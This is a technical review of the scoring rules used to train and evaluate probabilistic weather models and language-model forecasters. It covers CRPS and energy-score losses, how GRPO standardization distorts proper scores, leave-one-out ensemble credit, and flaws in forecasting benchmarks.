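The member that is 50 degrees off now adds 0.6 degrees to the penalty, which is enough for training to correct it. The best-scoring spread is now slightly too narrow, at 95% of the correct one for normally distributed outcomes and two members.

In forecasts from February to September 2024, AIFS-CRPS improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 5–20% for most variables above the surface. The finer-grid version also forecast precipitation better for about the first eight days and worse toward the end of the 15-day forecast. AIFS-CRPS was often worse high in the atmosphere, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the weights in the loss. They weighted each level by its air pressure, so errors at 50 hectopascals, about 20 kilometers up, counted one-twentieth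 as much as errors near the ground. The problem was worse in the version without a minimum weight. As in the days-against-dollars problem, the choice of weights determined which forecasts training improved.

ECMWF put an ensemble version, AIFS ENS, into operation alongside the physics-based system on July 1, 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* page, the second version replaced it on May 12, 2026, and produces 51 forecasts four times a day. The second version no longer uses the original loss, for reasons related to dependence.

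### Joint patterns from location-by-location scores

The almost fair CRPS scores each location separately. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) point out in *FourCastNet 3* that a perfect ensemble would keep the best possible CRPS even if its members were shuffled separately at every location. Each map would then be a patchwork of different forecasts that doesn't look like real weather.

Google DeepMind's FGN model nevertheless produces largely realistic maps. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained it on the fair CRPS with two ensemble members, averaged over all locations, variables and heights. They compared it with GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model trained explicitly to model the joint distribution of the next weather state. Several of their tests depend on how the separate values combine.

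| Quantity scored | Average improvement in CRPS over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Single values at single locations | 6.5% |
| Averages over regions 120 to 3,828 kilometers wide | 8.7% |
| Maximums over the same regions | 7.5% |
| Wind speed, calculated from separate forecasts of its eastward and northward parts | 4.8% |
| Difference between two pressure levels, important for tropical cyclones | 7.8% |

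FGN also forecast the tracks of tropical cyclones about as accurately three days ahead as GenCast did two days ahead.

One possible explanation is the final stage of training, in which the network takes its own forecasts as inputs for up to eight steps. An unrealistic map could then worsen later scores, so training would indirectly penalize bad dependence. But Alet and colleagues also trained a smaller version, the size of GenCast, without this stage. It still beat GenCast on more than 90% of single-location targets and generally did better on the joint tests.

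Alet and colleagues think the explanation lies in how randomness enters the network. For each member and time step, the network draws 32 random numbers, which adjust its calculations in the same way everywhere on the globe. These numbers account for all the variation in about 87 million outputs, so the network has no independent noise for each location. They "speculate" that under this constraint, the easiest way to get all the marginals right is to model how the outputs depend on each other.

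Shared randomness makes outputs move together, but not necessarily in the right way. Suppose a strike model draws one number $u$ between 0 and 1 and predicts a June start when $u$ is below 0.5. If it also predicts a large loss when $u$ is below 0.5, the two events always coincide. If it predicts a large loss when $u$ is above 0.5, they never coincide. If it predicts a large loss when $u$ is between 0.1 and 0.6, it reproduces the true two-by-two table. All three versions have the same marginal scores. A weather network has less room to learn a wrong pattern, because the same calculations must work at every location and on every date.

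The loss still leaves FGN some freedom in how it models dependence. Alet and colleagues found faint honeycomb patterns in FGN's maps that match the mesh on which the network computes. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports more such errors in FGN's operational successor. In that model's forecasts for weather stations, a single ensemble member tends to be too warm or too cold over the whole globe, and the error changes abruptly every six hours, when the model draws new random numbers. Rasp and colleagues attribute these artifacts to the loss, which lets the model "cheat" on the dependence to improve its local scores. The median and other quantiles at each location are largely free of these artifacts outside Antarctica.

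Such an error could matter a great deal to someone who needs a total or an average. Suppose the temperatures in 100 towns are each uncertain by 2 degrees, independently. Their average is uncertain by only 0.2 degrees. A model that shifts all the towns up or down together could match every town's distribution exactly and still make the average uncertain by 2 degrees. WeatherNext 3 is far from this extreme, and its rainfall forecasts show no systematic loss of skill when averaged over larger regions. In a six-week test in July and August 2026, it beat AIFS ENS v2 by roughly 10% in the first forecast week for variables above the surface. The two models differ in data and design as well as in their losses, so the result doesn't show which loss is better.

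### Putting dependence into the loss

The energy score can treat a whole map as one outcome, but simulation studies suggest that it responds weakly to errors in the dependence between quantities when there are many of them. Pacchiardi, Adewoyin and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization*, divide the map into small overlapping patches, score each patch, for example with the energy score, and add up the results. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, report that patched energy scores did best among the multivariate scores that Pacchiardi and colleagues tried in their weather experiments.

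Scoring a map in patches misses long-range dependence. Suppose one patch contains towns A and B, another contains B and C, and the weather in B is unrelated to the weather in A or C. The patched score is then the same whether A and C always have the same weather or their weather is unrelated. In theory, adding an energy score for the whole map fixes this.

The training loss of FourCastNet 3, a model from Nvidia and its partners, combines the CRPS at each location with a CRPS in the spectral domain, which represents a map as a sum of waves of different lengths. The size of each wave depends on the values at many locations, so scoring the waves also scores how those locations vary together. Scoring a total has a similar effect. Suppose two ports each lose either 0 or 2 billion dollars, with equal chances. If the losses occur together, the total is 0 or 4 billion, and if exactly one port has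 a loss each time, the total is always 2 billion. Each port's distribution is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires scoring the total as well.

Bonev and colleagues found that FourCastNet 3 beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and nearly matched GenCast. Fifteen days into a forecast, the strength of FourCastNet 3's waves was within about 20% of the real atmosphere's at every wavelength. They credit both the network's design and the loss, so this result alone does not measure how much the loss contributed. They also report that an earlier model with a spectral term for only the longer waves still blurred fine detail.

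Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) ran a more controlled test in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*. They first simulated sine waves with random starting points and scored forecasts with correct and incorrect wavelengths. The location-by-location CRPS was the same for every wavelength, because at any one point all the waves have the same distribution of heights. When they split each wave into smooth and fine parts and scored the parts separately, the correct wavelength scored best.

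Next, they finished training a partly trained AIFS-CRPS twice, once with the original loss and once with a loss that scored a smoothed map and the remaining fine detail separately. The two models had nearly identical CRPS, but the second had more realistic small-scale variation. ECMWF adopted this loss in AIFS ENS v2. The first version of AIFS ENS had to remove fine detail from the starting map at every step to stop spurious ripples from building up. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new loss replaced this workaround and, together with other changes to the model, reduced artifacts.

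The 2026 study by Lang and colleagues is the broadest comparison. They trained the same network with three losses: the almost fair CRPS, an energy score for the whole map, and an energy score for small neighborhoods combined with a lightly weighted one for the whole map. Forecast skill was similar, although in the tropics the neighborhood version did best and the whole-map version did somewhat worse than the others. They then trained a smaller network with twelve losses and compared the fine detail in its forecasts. The plain CRPS, which is a marginal score, and the whole-map energy score, which is a strictly proper joint score, both controlled this detail poorly. Every loss that treated large and small scales separately did better. The weight given to each scale and variable mattered at least as much as the method of separating the scales, and the choice of multivariate score mattered less.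 These networks were small and used a coarse grid and shortened training, so the losses might differ less in larger networks.

Other recent models show benefits and costs from spectral terms:

- *Vernier* (2026), a model of local surface weather, left imprints of field boundaries in its wind maps until its developers added a spectral term, which slightly reduced its skill at forecasting wind.
- Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, found that a spectral term stabilized training even with a large amount of random noise, so a model does not need FGN's small shared source.
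- The climate model in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) uses the fair CRPS without the "almost". Its spectral term still constrains the second member when the first matches the outcome at one location.

### What carries over to language models

A rollout that describes a whole scenario resembles one ensemble member. If a developer samples the rollouts independently, the fair energy score applies to them as it does to weather forecasts. A language model writes the loss after the date, so it can make the loss depend on the date without shared random numbers. But a reward based on marginals does not encourage it to get that dependence right. FGN's success is weak evidence that a language model would get it right anyway, because the proposed explanation for that success relies on the same calculations being applied at millions of similar locations.

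Weather models also have a fixed grid, so their developers can define neighborhoods and wavelengths once and use them for every forecast. Questions about strikes, elections and share prices have no common grid, so the developer of a language model would have to choose which features to score for each type of question. If the results on weights carry over to language models, the weights on those features deserve at least as much attention as the choice between, say, an energy score and a variogram score.

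The difference in data is even larger. ECMWF trained AIFS-CRPS on the years 1979 to 2017, which contain about 57,000 six-hour steps, and the model's finer grid has 542,080 points. That gives about 31 billion local comparisons for each variable, though neighboring ones are far from independent. A language model trained on 50,000 questions has only one outcome per question to learn from, and few of the questions closely resemble each other.

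Even weather models can overfit. Rasp and colleagues explain that a network learns to match its spread to its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new data, so its forecasts become too narrow. They counter this by randomly switching off parts of the network. A language model that memorized its training questions would become overconfident in the same way, even if it were trained with a proper score. Changes in the data can also make forecasts less accurate. When ECMWF upgraded the system that supplies the starting conditions, the first AIFS version's surface temperature errors rose by up to 20%, and the developers had to train the second version on the new data.

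Finally, a weather network's outputs are numbers that vary smoothly with its parameters, so training can calculate directly that one member's temperature in Paris should be slightly lower and which parameter changes would lower it. A language model produces words instead, and GRPO needs a separate reward for each rollout, while the CRPS and the energy score apply to the whole ensemble. Giving every rollout the ensemble's score would leave GRPO no way to distinguish between them, and rewarding each rollout only for its closeness to the outcome would teach the model to repeat a single central guess.

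The formula for the fair score suggests a solution. For one quantity, the penalty for rollout $j$ out of $m$ can be

$$|x_j - y| - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k \ne j} |x_j - x_k|,$$

the distance to the outcome minus the average distance to the other rollouts. Suppose losses of 1 billion and 3 billion dollars are equally likely, but three of four rollouts say 1 billion. Their expected penalty is 0.33 each, compared with −1 for the rollout that says 3 billion, so training makes the neglected answer more common. Once the two answers are equally common, their expected penalties are equal too. The fair energy score splits up in the same way for several quantities. This gives the model the right incentive on average, but each rollout supplies only one number to learn from, where a weather network gets a separate correction for every value on the map.

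## Experiments that train language models with scoring rules

When each rollout receives only one reward, the choice of proper score and the way the training code turns scores into updates determine whether the model still learns to forecast honestly.

### Five proper rewards, one model

Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, five times on the same yes-or-no questions, changing only the reward. The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. They used 7,076 questions for training and held back 965 for testing. Each trained model answered every test question five times, and the results below cover all 4,825 answers for each model.

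The five rewards, all strictly proper, are the log, Brier and spherical scores and two scores from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability $p$ given to what happened by $\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$. The beta family generalizes the Brier score by weighting errors differently across the probability scale. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on errors at probabilities near 12%, and Beta(8,8) on errors at probabilities near 50%.

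| Reward in training | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC (higher is better) | Average answer length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
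| None (untrained model) | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across ten groups of forecasts. The AUC is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast probability than one that did not.

Always forecasting the test set's base rate of 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204. All five trained models beat both this baseline and the untrained model, but the differences among the first four are too small to rank them. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, and their Brier scores ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a range that covers the first four rows of the table. Averaged over the seeds, the models trained with the log reward did slightly better than those trained with the Brier reward, even on the Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662).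 The Beta(8,8) score falls outside the range, but it comes from only one run.

The errors differed more than these similar scores did. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split each improvement into parts due to bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low, information is the variation in forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is the rest of the variation. The table gives each part as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score, with positive numbers for improvements.

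| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Reduced bias accounts for more than half of the improvement under every reward. The trained models gave many more low probabilities than the untrained one, which suggests that its probabilities were too high on average. Lowering the untrained model's forecasts might have achieved part of the gain, but the study does not include this baseline.

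With all three seeds, the Brier-trained models had more information, and the log-trained models had less noise and less bias. This could matter to users, because averaging reduces noise. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. A user who can get only one answer per question has more reason to prefer the log-trained model than a user who can combine several.

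Differences in answer length complicate all of these comparisons. The model trained with the Beta(8,8) reward wrote about seven times as much as the one trained with the spherical reward, so the runs used different amounts of computation, and the effect of the reward cannot be separated from that of longer reasoning. The experiment also covers only one base model and one set of training settings, which the researchers did not tune for each reward.

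### Why the rewards trained different forecasters

All strictly proper scores give the highest average reward to the same answer, but they differ in how quickly the reward falls as answers get worse. GRPO learns only from differences between the rewards of rollouts on the same question, so it does little to correct errors that barely change the reward. The next table shows how much higher a rollout's reward is for forecasting 40% instead of 50%, and 10% instead of 20%, when the event does not happen.

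| Reward | 40% instead of 50% | 10% instead of 20% | Second gain as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.182 | 0.118 | 65% |
| Brier | 0.090 | 0.030 | 33% |
| Spherical | 0.125 | 0.024 | 19% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.023 | 0.050 | 224% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.130 | 0.0007 | 0.6% |

In the training set, 73% of the questions resolved to "no", so many good forecasts are low. For low forecasts, Beta(8,8) gives good and bad rollouts nearly the same reward. This would explain why the model trained with it had a calibration error barely better than the untrained model's. The log and Beta(2,8) rewards put relatively more weight on low probabilities, and the models trained with them had the two lowest calibration errors. Their ranking may be luck, since one of the three repeated runs with the log reward had a calibration error of 0.063.

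With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give the right forecast for every question, all five rewards would lead to the same forecasts. But each run had 200 updates with a batch size of 32, so it used at most 6,400 questions, fewer than the training set contains. When training stops this early, the model has mostly corrected the errors that its reward penalized most. More training would reduce the differences between the forecasts, but if the model could not fit every question, the reward would still determine which errors it accepted to reduce others.

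### How GRPO can undo a proper score

Standard GRPO subtracts the mean reward of a group of rollouts from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation can make a dishonest forecast the best one.

Let $\rho(p)$ be the probability that the model answers $p$. Each update shifts these probabilities toward answers with higher rewards. If the code subtracts the same constant $b$ from every reward, the average update changes by $b$ times the sum of the changes in all the $\rho(p)$. That sum is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. The group mean is not quite a constant, since a rollout's own reward makes up a share $1/G$ of it in a group of $G$. The other rollouts' rewards do not depend on this rollout's answer, so their share has no effect on average. What remains is

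$$\text{average update} = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{G}\Big) \times \text{the update from the raw scores}.$$

With eight rollouts, the average update is seven-eighths as large and points in the same direction.

Division is different because all rollouts on a question share one outcome, and their rewards may vary more under one outcome than under the other. Let $q$ be the true probability, $\sigma_1$ the standard deviation of the rewards if the event happens, and $\sigma_0$ the standard deviation if it does not. Dividing by these numbers has the same effect as weighting the two outcomes by $1/\sigma_1$ and $1/\sigma_0$. As with outcome-dependent weights in weather verification, the best report moves, in this case to

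$$\tilde q = \frac{q/\sigma_1}{q/\sigma_1 + (1-q)/\sigma_0}.$$

Suppose a strike has a true probability of 0.8, and the forecast is 55% in half of the rollouts and 95% in the other half. If the strike happens, the Brier penalties are 0.2025 and 0.0025, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it does not, they are 0.3025 and 0.9025, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Dividing each outcome's probability by its standard deviation gives weights of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 for a strike and 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67 for no strike, so the new target is 8 / (8 + 0.67), or about 0.92.

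Dividing by the standard deviation can even reverse which of two answers training favors. If the true probability is 0.7, then 55% is closer to it than 95%, and the ordinary Brier reward favors 55% by 0.04 on average. After division, the two rewards are always two standard deviations apart. The 95% answer is ahead 70% of the time and behind the other 30%, so training favors it.

The target also moves as the model changes. Under the ordinary Brier reward, if "yes" is four times as common as "no", a forecast settles at 80% because each "no" pushes it down four times as hard as each "yes" pushes it up. If the rollouts lie close together, division makes the two pushes equally strong, so the more common outcome has the larger total effect and the forecast keeps drifting toward 100%.

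According to *AlphaBet*, Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec showed in 2025 that the division can cause overconfidence on yes-or-no outcomes. *AlphaBet* extends the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes, where the distortion can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. The distortion there disappears only if the rewards vary equally under every outcome. The proof's formula for the new target assumes a large group of rollouts that all have the same evidence, and it describes the direction of one update, not where training ends.

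### AlphaBet's agent and its ablations

*AlphaBet* also tests division by the standard deviation in practice, with an agent that finds its own evidence. The base model is GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters. At each forecast date, the agent can search an archive of news articles published by then, read them and run calculations before giving a probability for each possible outcome. Training used 3,965 forecasting tasks, drawn from 1,028 resolved events on the prediction market Polymarket, each at several dates. All the forecast dates fall after the base model's release, so it could not have memorized the outcomes. The reward was the negative Brier score plus a format penalty. Training used 16 rollouts per task and did not divide by the standard deviation.

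The main test set, Forecast-Dojo, contains 797 tasks about 230 events from March to May 2026. FutureX is a separate benchmark. The Brier scores here add up squared errors over all outcomes, so they can reach 2.

| Forecaster | Brier, Forecast-Dojo | Most likely outcome correct, Forecast-Dojo | Brier, FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 |
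| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 |
| Trained on several dates, with a notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 |

Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. Compared with training on one date, it lowered the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before an event closed, and by 0.017 for those made within three days of closing. The notebook, which carried the agent's beliefs from one date to the next, did not improve the forecasts. The paper suggests this is because training rewarded each date separately, so the agent received no reward for writing a note that improved later forecasts.

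To find out where the gain came from, the experimenters saved the articles that the trained and untrained agents had collected, then gave each collection to several models that could not search. The trained agent's articles improved every model's Brier score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When both agents read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better, and with no articles it still scored 0.035 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities better, and some came from better default probabilities.

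The test of standardization (dividing the reward by the group's standard deviation) used shorter training runs that differed only in the reward and in whether the code standardized it.

| Reward | Standardized? | Brier score | Log score | Unreadable answers, out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 2.127 | 10 |
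| Log | No | 0.687 | 1.542 | 13 |

Standardization made the forecasts worse on both the Brier and log scores, whichever one served as the reward. With the log reward, the standardized run ended with a worse Brier score than the untrained model. Unreadable answers, which received the worst possible score, account for about half of the Brier gap between the two Brier-reward runs but none of the gap under the log reward. Among the readable forecasts, the share that ranked the right outcome first did not differ significantly, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the damage. The damage was mainly to calibration, with probabilities that were too extreme, as the two-outcome argument predicts.

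Turtel and colleagues also left out the division, so their comparison of rewards does not suffer from this problem.

### Clipping, format penalties and drift penalties

Programmers also add terms to a reward to keep training stable, and these can change the best report. The log score, for example, needs a limit to avoid infinite penalties, so Turtel and colleagues limit the forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring it. Reports of 0% and 0.1% then get the same reward, so the score is no longer strictly proper, but no false report earns a higher expected reward than an honest one.

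*AlphaBet*'s log reward instead raises the probability of the outcome that occurred to 0.001 if it is lower, without adjusting the other probabilities. This rule is not proper. A forecaster who moves probability away from a very unlikely outcome gains if another outcome occurs and loses little if the unlikely one does, because the floor caps the penalty. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who thinks an event has a probability below about 0.27% gets a better expected score by reporting zero than by reporting that probability.

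The floor hardly matters for yes-or-no questions, but it could matter for a joint forecast on a fine grid. On a grid of 500 equally likely cells, the honest forecast gives each cell 0.2% and has a log penalty of 6.21. With the floor, the best-scoring report spreads its probability over only 368 cells and gives the other 132 zero, for an average penalty of 6.17. A developer using a grid this fine would need a much lower floor or the Brier score, which needs no floor.

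Turtel and colleagues set the penalty for an unreadable answer at 1 for the Brier and beta rewards and 8 for the log reward, so that no valid forecast could do worse. This penalty equals the one for the worst possible forecast under the Brier reward, but is twice as large under Beta(8,8). Since at most 0.27% of test answers were unreadable, the researchers do not expect this difference to affect their comparison. *AlphaBet* checks more: whether the answer is in the required format, whether the probabilities are numbers that add up to between 0.95 and 1.05, and whether the agent called only tools that exist.

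Format penalties can also shrink the differences among readable forecasts when rewards are standardized within a group. Suppose seven of eight rollouts have Brier penalties around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the eighth is unreadable and gets a penalty of 1. The group's standard deviation rises to 0.30, so the differences among the seven readable forecasts count only a sixth as much as they would without the eighth.

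Many developers also penalize a model for drifting from its original version, to preserve its other abilities. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the code multiplies by a coefficient $\beta$ and subtracts from the reward. The best-scoring model then gives answer $p$ with a probability proportional to

$$\rho_0(p)\, e^{R(p)/\beta},$$

where $\rho_0$ is the original model's distribution of answers and $R(p)$ the expected reward. Suppose the original answers center on 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the true probability is 80%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The average answer of the best-scoring model is then 78.6% with $\beta = 0.001$, 74% with 0.005 and 65% with 0.02. Turtel and colleagues left this penalty out because it trades forecast quality for closeness to the original model, and *AlphaBet*'s agent trained without it as well.

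### Scoring the rollouts as a set

So far each rollout has contained a complete forecast. A developer can instead let each rollout name a single value and treat the whole group as the forecast, like the members of a weather ensemble. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, train models this way. They call their method the Distribution-Aware Reward, or DAR. It scores the group by the CRPS and credits each rollout with the difference it makes:

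$$\text{credit}_k = R(\text{all rollouts}) - R(\text{all rollouts except } k),$$

where $R$ is the negative CRPS.

In the paper's example, the correct value is 5 and three rollouts answer 3, 4 and 8. The average distance to the target is 2. The spread term, half the average distance over all pairs including each answer with itself, is 1.11, so $R = 1.11 - 2 = -0.89$. Removing the 3 lowers $R$ to −1, so the 3 earns a credit of 0.11. Removing only the 4 or only the 8 lowers $R$ to −1.25, so each of those earns 0.36. A reward based on squared error would rank the 8 last, but the CRPS gives the 8 as much credit as the 4 because the 8 is the only answer above the target.

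Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to predict how fast a program for graphics chips runs, how much memory a Python program needs, and three chemical properties of molecules. They used 12 rollouts per question.

| Training method | Rank correlation, running time | Rank correlation, memory | Error, hydration energy of molecules | Coverage error of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
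| Imitating correct answers | 0.61 | 0.93 | 2.76 | 0.15 |
| Squared-error reward | 0.60 | 0.92 | 2.56 | 0.42 |
| DAR | 0.66 | 0.96 | 2.36 | 0.03 |

The last column gives the gap between 90% and the share of correct values that fell inside the model's 90% intervals, averaged over all five tasks. The squared-error reward did worst because it favors repeating one central guess. On the running-time task, answers from the model trained with it had a standard deviation of 0.001 milliseconds, compared with 0.005 for DAR and 0.014 for imitation. But Park and colleagues rescaled the spread of every model's answers before measuring coverage, so DAR's gap of 0.03 does not show that its spread was right before rescaling. DAR had the best CRPS on four of the five tasks. It did worse than imitation on running time (0.339 compared with 0.307), which Park and colleagues attribute to a distribution that was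 too narrow for a few difficult cases.

Two features of the method would tend to make forecasts too narrow. The first is the small-ensemble bias of the usual CRPS. With 12 rollouts and normally distributed outcomes, the best-scoring spread is about 85% of the true one. Park and colleagues acknowledge the bias and note that it shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. The fair CRPS would remove it, and the credits in the example would then be −0.33 for the 3, −0.33 for the 4 and 0.67 for the 8.

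Park and colleagues also divide the credits by their standard deviation. This makes the reward independent of units, which they consider an advantage. But it also reduces the weight of surprising outcomes, as it does for probabilities. Suppose many rollouts predict strike losses spread evenly between 1 and 3 billion dollars. The standard deviation of their credits is four times as large if the actual loss is above 3 billion as if it is exactly 2 billion. After division, a typical credit is equally large in both cases, so the surprising outcome no longer has extra influence and the model has less reason to widen its forecasts. The paper does not test DAR without the division, so it is unclear how much of the narrowness the division explains.

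On the running-time task, using more than eight rollouts barely improved the rank correlation, which was 0.59 with four rollouts, 0.65 with eight and 0.66 with either 12 or 24. Scoring the group added little computation, about 0.04% of each training step.

### Probabilities over ordered bins

In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to predict how much faster a new GPU program would run than a reference program. Each rollout stated a full distribution over eight bins, from much slower to more than four times faster. One version of the reward was 1 for naming the correct bin and 0 otherwise. The other two added either a Brier score or a CRPS over the ordered bins. Honest reporting remains optimal with either addition, because honest probabilities also identify the most likely bin.

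The Brier score did better than the CRPS, although one would expect the CRPS to suit ordered bins better because it gives credit for near misses. The table shows changes from the untrained model.

| Reward | Share of the best speedup found | Calibration error | Error of the most likely bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bin only | −1.29 points | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Correct bin and CRPS | −1.05 points | −0.025 | +0.100 |
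| Correct bin and Brier | +2.06 points | −0.106 | +0.130 |

The first column shows how close a search comes to the fastest available program if it tests only the programs the model ranks highest. The untrained model reached 82.9% with a standard deviation of 3.9 points across repeated tests, so differences of 2 or 3 points may be noise. The improvement in calibration is clearer, though the best model's calibration error was still about 0.34. All three rewards increased the error in the last column.

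This is weak evidence against the CRPS, because the two scores did not have equal weight. Khan and colleagues divided the CRPS by seven, the number of boundaries between bins, to keep it between 0 and 1. A model that puts all its probability one bin away from the truth then loses 0.14 under the CRPS but 1 under the Brier score. The bonus for the correct bin is 1 in both cases. The bonus therefore far outweighed the CRPS, which would explain why combining the two gave results so close to those of the bonus alone. A fair test would vary the weight on each score.

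### From single numbers to whole scenarios

For a joint forecast, each rollout could describe one scenario, such as a strike's start date and its cost. Leave-one-out credit requires only a score for a set of scenarios, so the energy score can replace the CRPS. The developer would first have to choose a common scale for days and dollars and a point to represent "no strike".

A small example shows that this would reward the right dependence. Suppose outcomes follow the true two-by-two table of June starts and large losses, and each of the four combinations is the answer in one of four rollouts, as if the events were independent. On average, the rollouts with the answers "both" and "neither" receive 0.06 more credit than the other two, so training would make them more common. If the two events were credited separately, the total credit would average the same for all four rollouts.

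A variogram score could give dependence more weight, but with 12 rollouts it would need its own correction. The score squares the error of an average estimated from the rollouts, so random variation in that average adds to the penalty and again favors forecasts that are too narrow.

The energy score has already been used to train a language model, though for a different purpose. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compress four tokens (word fragments) of text into a vector of 128 numbers and train a model to predict the next vector instead of the next token. The possible vectors cannot be listed, so the model cannot give each one a probability, as the usual log score requires. The energy score needs only samples. Shao and colleagues report that the model performs about as well as strong conventional ones with much less computation. This shows that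 the score can be used to train a language model on outcomes with many dimensions. But because the model's output is a vector, training can correct each number in it directly, as in a weather network. Scenarios written in words cannot be corrected this way.

Shao and colleagues also evaluate their model with a Brier score that they estimate from samples alone. The same idea would work for scenarios on a grid. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two independent rollouts and $y$ is the outcome, then

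$$1 + \mathbf{1}\{x_1 = x_2\} - \mathbf{1}\{x_1 = y\} - \mathbf{1}\{x_2 = y\}$$

equals the joint Brier score on average. On a fine grid, however, rollouts would rarely match each other or the outcome, so most groups would produce no learning signal.

None of these five studies used a joint score to train a model to forecast several linked quantities about future events, though other studies may have. The experiments show that proper scores can improve probabilities for single events, that standardization makes those probabilities worse, and that leave-one-out credit works for single numbers with known answers. Leave-one-out credit might also teach a model how a strike's date and cost depend on each other, but this is an inference. Learning could be much slower for real events than for molecules, because each question about an event has only one noisy outcome, while a molecule's properties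 are nearly fixed. Rewarding coherence between related answers might help, since it does not require waiting for outcomes.

A direct test would be to train the same model twice on questions about dates and costs, once with separate CRPS credits and once with energy-score credits, using fair scores and no standardization. The shuffling test would then show whether the second model had learned more about the dependence between dates and costs. Each reward would need several seeds, because even on yes-or-no questions the variation between seeds was as large as most of the differences between rewards.

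## Tests of language models on quantities, dates and related questions

An evaluator can sometimes use a score that would be harmful in training, because a model does not adapt its answers to the score when it is only being tested. Recent benchmarks use both proper and improper scores. Together they test probabilities, dates, amounts, conditional answers and the consistency of related answers, but none of those described here scores a full joint forecast against the actual outcomes.

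### Probabilities scored by absolute error

In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on five long news stories, including a conflict between the United States and Iran and an escalation of US tariffs. They turned each story into a dated timeline of news and social media posts, then hid everything after a cutoff date, using 25 cutoffs per story. The models gave probabilities for about 25,000 yes-or-no questions and dates for about 2,800 coming events. To keep the models from answering from memory, the researchers replaced every name and shifted every date in a story by the same number of days. Restoring the real names and dates raised the average score for probabilities by only 1 point, so memory seems to have had little effect on those forecasts.

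The score for probabilities runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

$$\text{Score} = 100\,\Big(1 - \frac{\sum_q w_q\,|p_q - y_q|}{\sum_q w_q}\Big).$$

The weights $w_q$ favor questions that resolve soon and questions with longer time windows. They are fixed in advance, so they don't encourage exaggeration. The absolute error does encourage it, because it is one minus the probability given to what happened, the same rule as in the example of the die. Someone who believes that an event has a probability of 70% expects 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 points for answering 70% and 70 points for answering 100%. The best answer is 100% for any belief above 50% and 0% for any belief below 50%. A model that answers this way gets a score equal to its weighted percentage of correct yes-or-no calls, although Wang and colleagues wanted a measure that rewards expressions of uncertainty over merely correct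 calls.

The reported "calibration score" does not measure calibration. For events that happened, it equals the average probability the model gave them, and for events that did not, it equals 100 minus that average. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.4 on the first group and 84.3 on the second, so it gave an average probability of about 46% to events that happened and 16% to events that did not. For GPT-5.5, the averages were about 74% and 22%. The score rises as the gap between the two averages widens, and a model can widen the gap by exaggerating its confidence. Overall, GPT-5.5 scored 75.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.5, while always answering 50% would score 50.

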